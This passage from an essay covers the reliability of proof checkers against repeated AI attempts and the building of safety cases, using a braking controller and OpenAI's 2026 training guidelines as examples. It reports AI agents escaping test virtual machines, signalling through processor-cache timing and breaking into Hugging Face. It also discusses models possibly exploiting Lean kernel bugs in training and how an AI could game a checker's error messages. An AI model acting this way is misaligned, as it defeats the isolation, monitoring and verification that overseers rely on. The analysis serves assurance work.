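For α = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 63 percent. A thousand attempts is not unusual for a machine. In the earlier example, about 1.4 in 10,000 accepted claims were false. After a thousand attempts at each claim, the figure rises to about 660 in 10,000, even if all the true claims are now accepted.

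To keep the total below 1 percent over 1,000 attempts, α has to be below about one in 100,000. Showing that by testing requires a run of 300,000 false claims without a mistake. For a million attempts, the test requires 300 million false claims.

The formula can overstate the risk when an AI submits near copies of one bad idea, because a checker usually gives the same verdict each time it sees the same proof. It can also understate the risk, which is more dangerous. Suppose a false proof passes only if it has the right setting for each of 20 yes-or-no features. A random attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing, but if each error message reveals one wrong feature, an AI needs at most 21 attempts. An AI that can read the checker's source code may need only one. Even a perfect measurement of α on random claims would not predict how quickly such a search succeeds.

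Past bug rates are also misleading. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on who uses it and how, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users can ignore such rare faults, but an attacker can exploit them as well as any others. Lean's kernel had few known soundness bugs until AI models started looking for them, so its earlier record reflected how hard people had searched as much as how many bugs there were.

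The probability of perfection holds up better, because a checker without a fault rejects every false proof, however many an AI submits and however cleverly it chooses them. Compare a checker that certainly has a fault with one that is perfect with probability 0.95. If either is faulty, each wrong attempt passes with a chance of one in a thousand:

| Wrong attempts | Chance of a false acceptance, certainly faulty | Chance of a false acceptance, perfect with probability 0.95 |
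|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | practically certain | 5.0% |

Even a directed search can't raise the last column above 5 percent. The same reasoning applies to the two-channel bound. Suppose a regulator requires acceptance by both an ordinary kernel and a checker with its own correctness proof. If an attacker knows a fault in the ordinary kernel, pA is 1 for the proofs he submits, and the product pA × pB becomes pB. The ordinary kernel still guards against honest mistakes, but the chance of stopping the attacker is only the chance that the verified checker, its compiler and its hardware have no fault he can use.

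A developer can lower the risk by keeping one checker out of the search and running it only once, on the finished proof, so that the AI can't learn from its rejections. This helps less if the checker's source code is public. The developer should also publish how many attempts came before the successful one, since a proof accepted on the first attempt is stronger evidence than one accepted on the millionth.

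### A bet on Lean

No one has measured how often an AI would get a false proof past Lean's defences if it tried. In 2026, two formal methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, made a public bet of $256 on a closely related question. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice. Max wins if, within a year, all of the following happen:

- Someone publishes a flawed Lean proof that an AI generated, and it passes comparator, Lean's strictest standard check.
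- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine it and discuss it publicly, for instance on the community's chat forum.
- It takes them at least 48 hours to find the flaw, which may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement of the theorem.

Max, who has worked in both cybersecurity and formal methods, expects companies to train their models heavily on Lean, because it is convenient to reward a model when the kernel accepts its proof. Models trained this way often learn to cheat. He thinks one may already have done so, since it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the kernel bugs it reported by looking for them or found some because a model cheated in training. Because of his security work, he also doesn't rule out strange attacks, such as ones that exploit the physics of memory chips.

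Thomas, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI models to exploit them, but he is betting that people will notice. Lean lets programmers inspect a proof in many ways besides running the kernel, and he thinks an exploit that one method misses will usually look odd in another. For example, the faulty definition in the false Collatz disproof causes an error when someone writes it out as ordinary source code. Investigators can also study comparator's exported data without running the attacker's program.

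The Collatz case supports Thomas, because reviewers, including Claude, could tell that the disproof was cheating. But people are more likely to suspect a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture than a proof of something everybody already believes. Thomas thinks people can audit a short proof well, but he is much less confident that they would catch an exploit inside a huge one. He also admits that he paid little attention to wrong statements in the part of the project that readers trust.

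The result of the bet won't be an estimate of α, whoever wins. Max could win because of a misleading theorem statement that every kernel correctly accepted. Thomas could win because nobody published a suitable proof, or because somebody published a false one and nobody found the flaw during the year.

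## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A regulator deciding whether to approve a verified system must judge the specification, proof, arithmetic and hardware together. She can learn little about one of them from a good estimate for another. Engineers usually combine the evidence on all four in a structured argument called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a particular context of deployment, so a case for motorway driving doesn't cover driving in a car park.

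According to Bloomfield and Rushby, safety cases first had to include an argument for how a system's design and tests together make it safe in the 1970s. In the 1990s, engineers began to organise the argument as a tree. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims support it, and evidence such as a test result or a proof supports the narrowest ones.

### A braking controller as an example

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) discusses an emergency braking system for a car. Let S be the set of states that engineers know to be safe, such as combinations of speed and distance that leave room to stop. The braking system EB is safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, which means braking from any state in S leads to a state in S.

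Suppose a manufacturer builds a neural controller for this task and proves that it meets the requirement within a world model of the car and the road. The world model includes occasional brake failures, so the proof leaves a risk of 0.0001 a year. The chip that runs the controller produces attestation reports. The main claim is that the controller will not let the car hit the vehicle ahead during its first year on approved roads, apart from that risk. Four narrower claims support it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

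| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it might fail | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification and world model fit real driving | Accident records and track measurements | Nobody measured braking on wet leaves | 0.05 |
| The car's arithmetic does not differ harmfully from the proof's | A proven limit on rounding errors | A new software library adds in a different order | 0.01 |
| The car runs the verified controller | A report signed by the chip | Somebody has extracted the signing key | 0.005 |
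| The proof is correct | Two checkers accepted the certificate | Both checkers have the same bug | 0.001 |

### Logic first, then confidence

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework for safety cases, separates two questions: whether the main claim follows if all the supporting claims are true, and how strongly anyone should believe those supporting claims.

The first question is whether the conclusion follows from the claims. Many safety cases contain steps in which the narrower claims make the broader one likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if its premises are. The braking argument doesn't yet meet this standard, because all four claims could be true and the car could still crash if its parking assistant cancelled the brake command. The engineer has to add a fifth claim, that the list covers every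 way the controller could fail, and support it with a systematic search for hazards. If she can't support it yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking the gap with a placeholder so that nobody forgets it.

Evidence can fit a claim without supporting it, because it might fit just as well if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who use a program to judge test results but have validated it only against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, this validation is no evidence that the program judges the changed parts correctly.

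One way to measure the weight of evidence e for a claim c is a formula from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure gives evidence a weight of 1 if it could appear only when the claim is true, 0 if it is equally likely either way, and a negative number if it counts against the claim. Suppose the car stops where the world model predicts in 95 percent of dry track tests if the model is good, and in 70 percent if it is bad. A successful dry test then has a weight of only 0.15. If a good model would also pass 95 percent of tests on a cold, wet road, but a bad model only 15 percent, a successful wet test has a weight of 0.73.

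An engineer who keeps the two questions separate can see what kind of repair she needs. Another thousand track tests would raise her confidence in the world model, but they wouldn't help with the parking assistant if the test car didn't have one.

### Looking for reasons the argument might fail

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a reason the argument might fail. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't justify the claim, for example because the manufacturer measured the brakes on last year's model. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test in which the car stops two metres too late.

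OpenAI found rebutting defeaters when it tested how well it isolates AI agents during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI had agents attack its safeguards, and some found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. Agents also communicated by changing data in a processor's cache, a small fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load. An argument that agents can't communicate because they have no network connection would not have covered this channel.

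In Assurance 2.0, engineers must answer each defeater, either by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the case. OpenAI answered the escapes directly by fixing flaws in several virtual machines. For the communication problem, it added monitoring for agents trying to work together. That answer is weaker because the monitoring could miss an attempt, so some doubt remains. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that doubts always remain, provided people have examined each known one and consciously decided to accept it.

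People who build a safety case want it to succeed, so they tend to overlook defeaters. One remedy is to build a countercase, an argument for the opposite conclusion. For the braking controller, somebody would try to show that the car will hit the vehicle ahead. Even a failed attempt may reveal a condition that nobody had written down.

### A risk budget

By the sum rule for conditional guarantees, the probability of a collision is at most the four doubts plus the remaining risk:

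0.05 + 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0661

The following table shows how the bound would change if the manufacturer improved one part at a time:

| Improvement | Bound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0661 |
| A proof checker ten times as reliable | 0.0652 |
| A perfect proof checker | 0.0651 |
| Attestation that never fails | 0.0611 |
| Arithmetic that matches the proof exactly | 0.0561 |
| Half as much doubt about the specification and world model | 0.0411 |

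About three quarters of the total comes from the specification and world model, so even if the manufacturer eliminated every other term, the bound would fall only to 0.05. Halving the doubt about the specification and world model would lower the bound more. In principle, one test could do this. By Bayes' rule, it is enough that a good specification always passes the test and a bad one passes about half the time. Such a test is hard to find because a specification is often wrong in a way that nobody has thought of.

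Money is sometimes better spent on reducing a smaller term than the largest one. If halving the doubt about the specification costs £10 million and matching the arithmetic costs £1 million, the manufacturer should start with the arithmetic, because each million spent there lowers the bound four times as much.

The doubt of 0.001 about the proof checker is reasonable only if nobody is trying to get a false proof accepted. If an AI made thousands of attempts at the braking proof, this doubt could go from the smallest of the four to the largest, so the table doesn't show that proof checkers are unimportant.

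Like any such sum, the total may be far too high, because many faults never cause a collision. If only one specification error in 20 led to a collision within the year, the first term would be 0.0025 and the total 0.0186. Allowing for supports that fail together would reduce the total less, to no lower than 0.0501.

A forgotten link, by contrast, makes the sum too low. If the engineer has overlooked a 0.03 chance that the parking assistant interferes and causes a collision, the correct sum is 0.0961, and nothing in her original calculation would reveal the error. She can add a term for everything she has missed, but she has little evidence for how large it should be. Past projects may help if someone recorded the failures that their safety cases left out.

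### The objection to the numbers

Many engineers would object that a figure like 0.0661 is spurious because nobody measured the 0.05 that went into it. Another expert might have said 0.01 or 0.2, which would give a total of 0.0261 or 0.2161. A figure with three significant digits still looks like a measurement, and a manufacturer that has to stay below some limit can adjust its guesses until the total is low enough. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend numerical values in most cases, and find that even rough ratings such as low, medium and high help a great deal.

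However, a regulator who approves the car has decided that the doubt about the specification is small enough, even if she leaves out the number. If the engineer describes that doubt as "low" in the safety case, he may mean one in ten and the regulator may read it as one in a thousand, and neither will notice the disagreement. Writing 0.05 instead gives critics a specific figure to dispute.

The objection is right about the total, but the numbers are still worth including. Bloomfield and Rushby find it very informative to try a range of values and see what changes. In the braking example, the specification remains the largest source of doubt as long as its term is above 0.01, so two experts who disagree about whether the term is 0.02 or 0.2 can still agree that the specification is the main problem. The regulator can rely on that conclusion much more than on the claim that the risk is below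 7 percent. A sensible safety case would give and justify a range for each number, and wouldn't let approval depend on the third digit.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

The developers of the most capable AI models began to discuss safety cases seriously in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that they should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases that year, using the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of the term. The sketches concern a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, and might also be able to deliberately do badly on tests or undermine monitoring. Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible and described a limit on the probability of a catastrophe as the ideal.

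The companies' 2025 policies required something similar to a safety case, without always using the term. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ruled out deploying a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until the company had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies from that year, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

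In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, while it gathered more evidence of alignment. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should not continue any frontier run of this kind without structured safety documentation. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

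The guidelines cover three kinds of technical safeguard: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, and monitoring it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the review process. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes up both in a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The dissent is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

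The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model has to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public.

Formal proof has almost no part in this. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, outlines the September guidelines, and the measures it lists are tests, reviews, isolation, monitoring and procedures for investigating incidents. The lack of proofs is understandable, since nobody can yet prove a useful limit on what a large language model will do. Proofs could contribute more to the claim that a model can't escape, because a virtual machine is ordinary software with a fairly clear specification. But a proof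 about the virtual machine's logic would probably not have ruled out communication through the processor's cache, because models of software usually leave out how long each operation takes.

OpenAI's argument is also structured differently from the braking example. The braking guarantee is a chain in which any one failure can cause harm, so the doubts about each link add up. OpenAI relies on layers of protection, and serious harm occurs only if several fail together. As with redundant sensors, multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently, and a model skilled enough to escape its isolation may also be able to avoid the monitor. A safety case that relies on layers therefore needs evidence about how they fail together.

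thezvi approves of the guidelines as a goal but doesn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that the approach depends on listing risks, which is the same weakness as the forgotten link in the sum. thezvi also wants an attempt by a model to do something forbidden to count as an incident even when the safeguards prevent it. That seems right. A blocked escape supports the claim that the isolation works, but it is evidence against the claim that the model behaves as intended, and a case that rests on both claims should record it under both.

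### When a safety case lapses

A safety case stops being valid when something it relies on changes or turns out to be false, even if the system is just as safe as before.

If the manufacturer retrains the braking controller, its weights change, and the hash in the chip's report no longer matches the one in the certificate. The new network needs a new proof, but the measurements of the brakes are still valid.

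A safety case for driving on motorways doesn't extend to a new use, such as towing a caravan, even though the software is the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a comparable problem with a model that works on a task for a long time. In limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

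Suppose someone finds a fault in a proof checker that the manufacturer used, and the engineer raises her doubt about the proof from 0.001 to 0.2 until she knows more. The bound then rises from 0.0661 to 0.2651. This is often the easiest lapse to repair. If she kept the certificate, she can run it through the corrected checker; otherwise she has to repeat the whole verification.

If cars on the road need more distance to stop than the world model assumes, checking the proof again won't fix the violated assumption. The manufacturer has to put weaker brakes into the world model and look for a new proof, which may not exist for the same controller.

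Someone has to notice these events and work out which claims they affect. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating part of this work. Its example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. Each claim is linked to the proof or measurement behind it, with an estimate of the cost of producing that evidence again. A monitor on the robot reopens a claim when an assumption fails or when confidence in the claim drops below a set level, such as 0.95. After a software update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and start with those that matter most for safety or cost least to renew.

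Only the part that works before deployment has been built so far. It automatically regenerates the argument when results from one of the two verification tools change, but engineers still link the other tool's results by hand.

Regular reviews can catch changes that no monitor detects. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if connecting the model to other software increases the risk. Six months is too long to wait when someone has published a way to bypass a safeguard. 卜 reports that, for such cases, OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected training run immediately.

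When a guarantee lapses, pausing is reasonable for a training run, which can resume later. But switching off the braking controller might cause more collisions than leaving it on with a lapsed guarantee. The manufacturer should therefore estimate the risk of each option in advance and state in the safety case what the car will do while engineers renew the guarantee.
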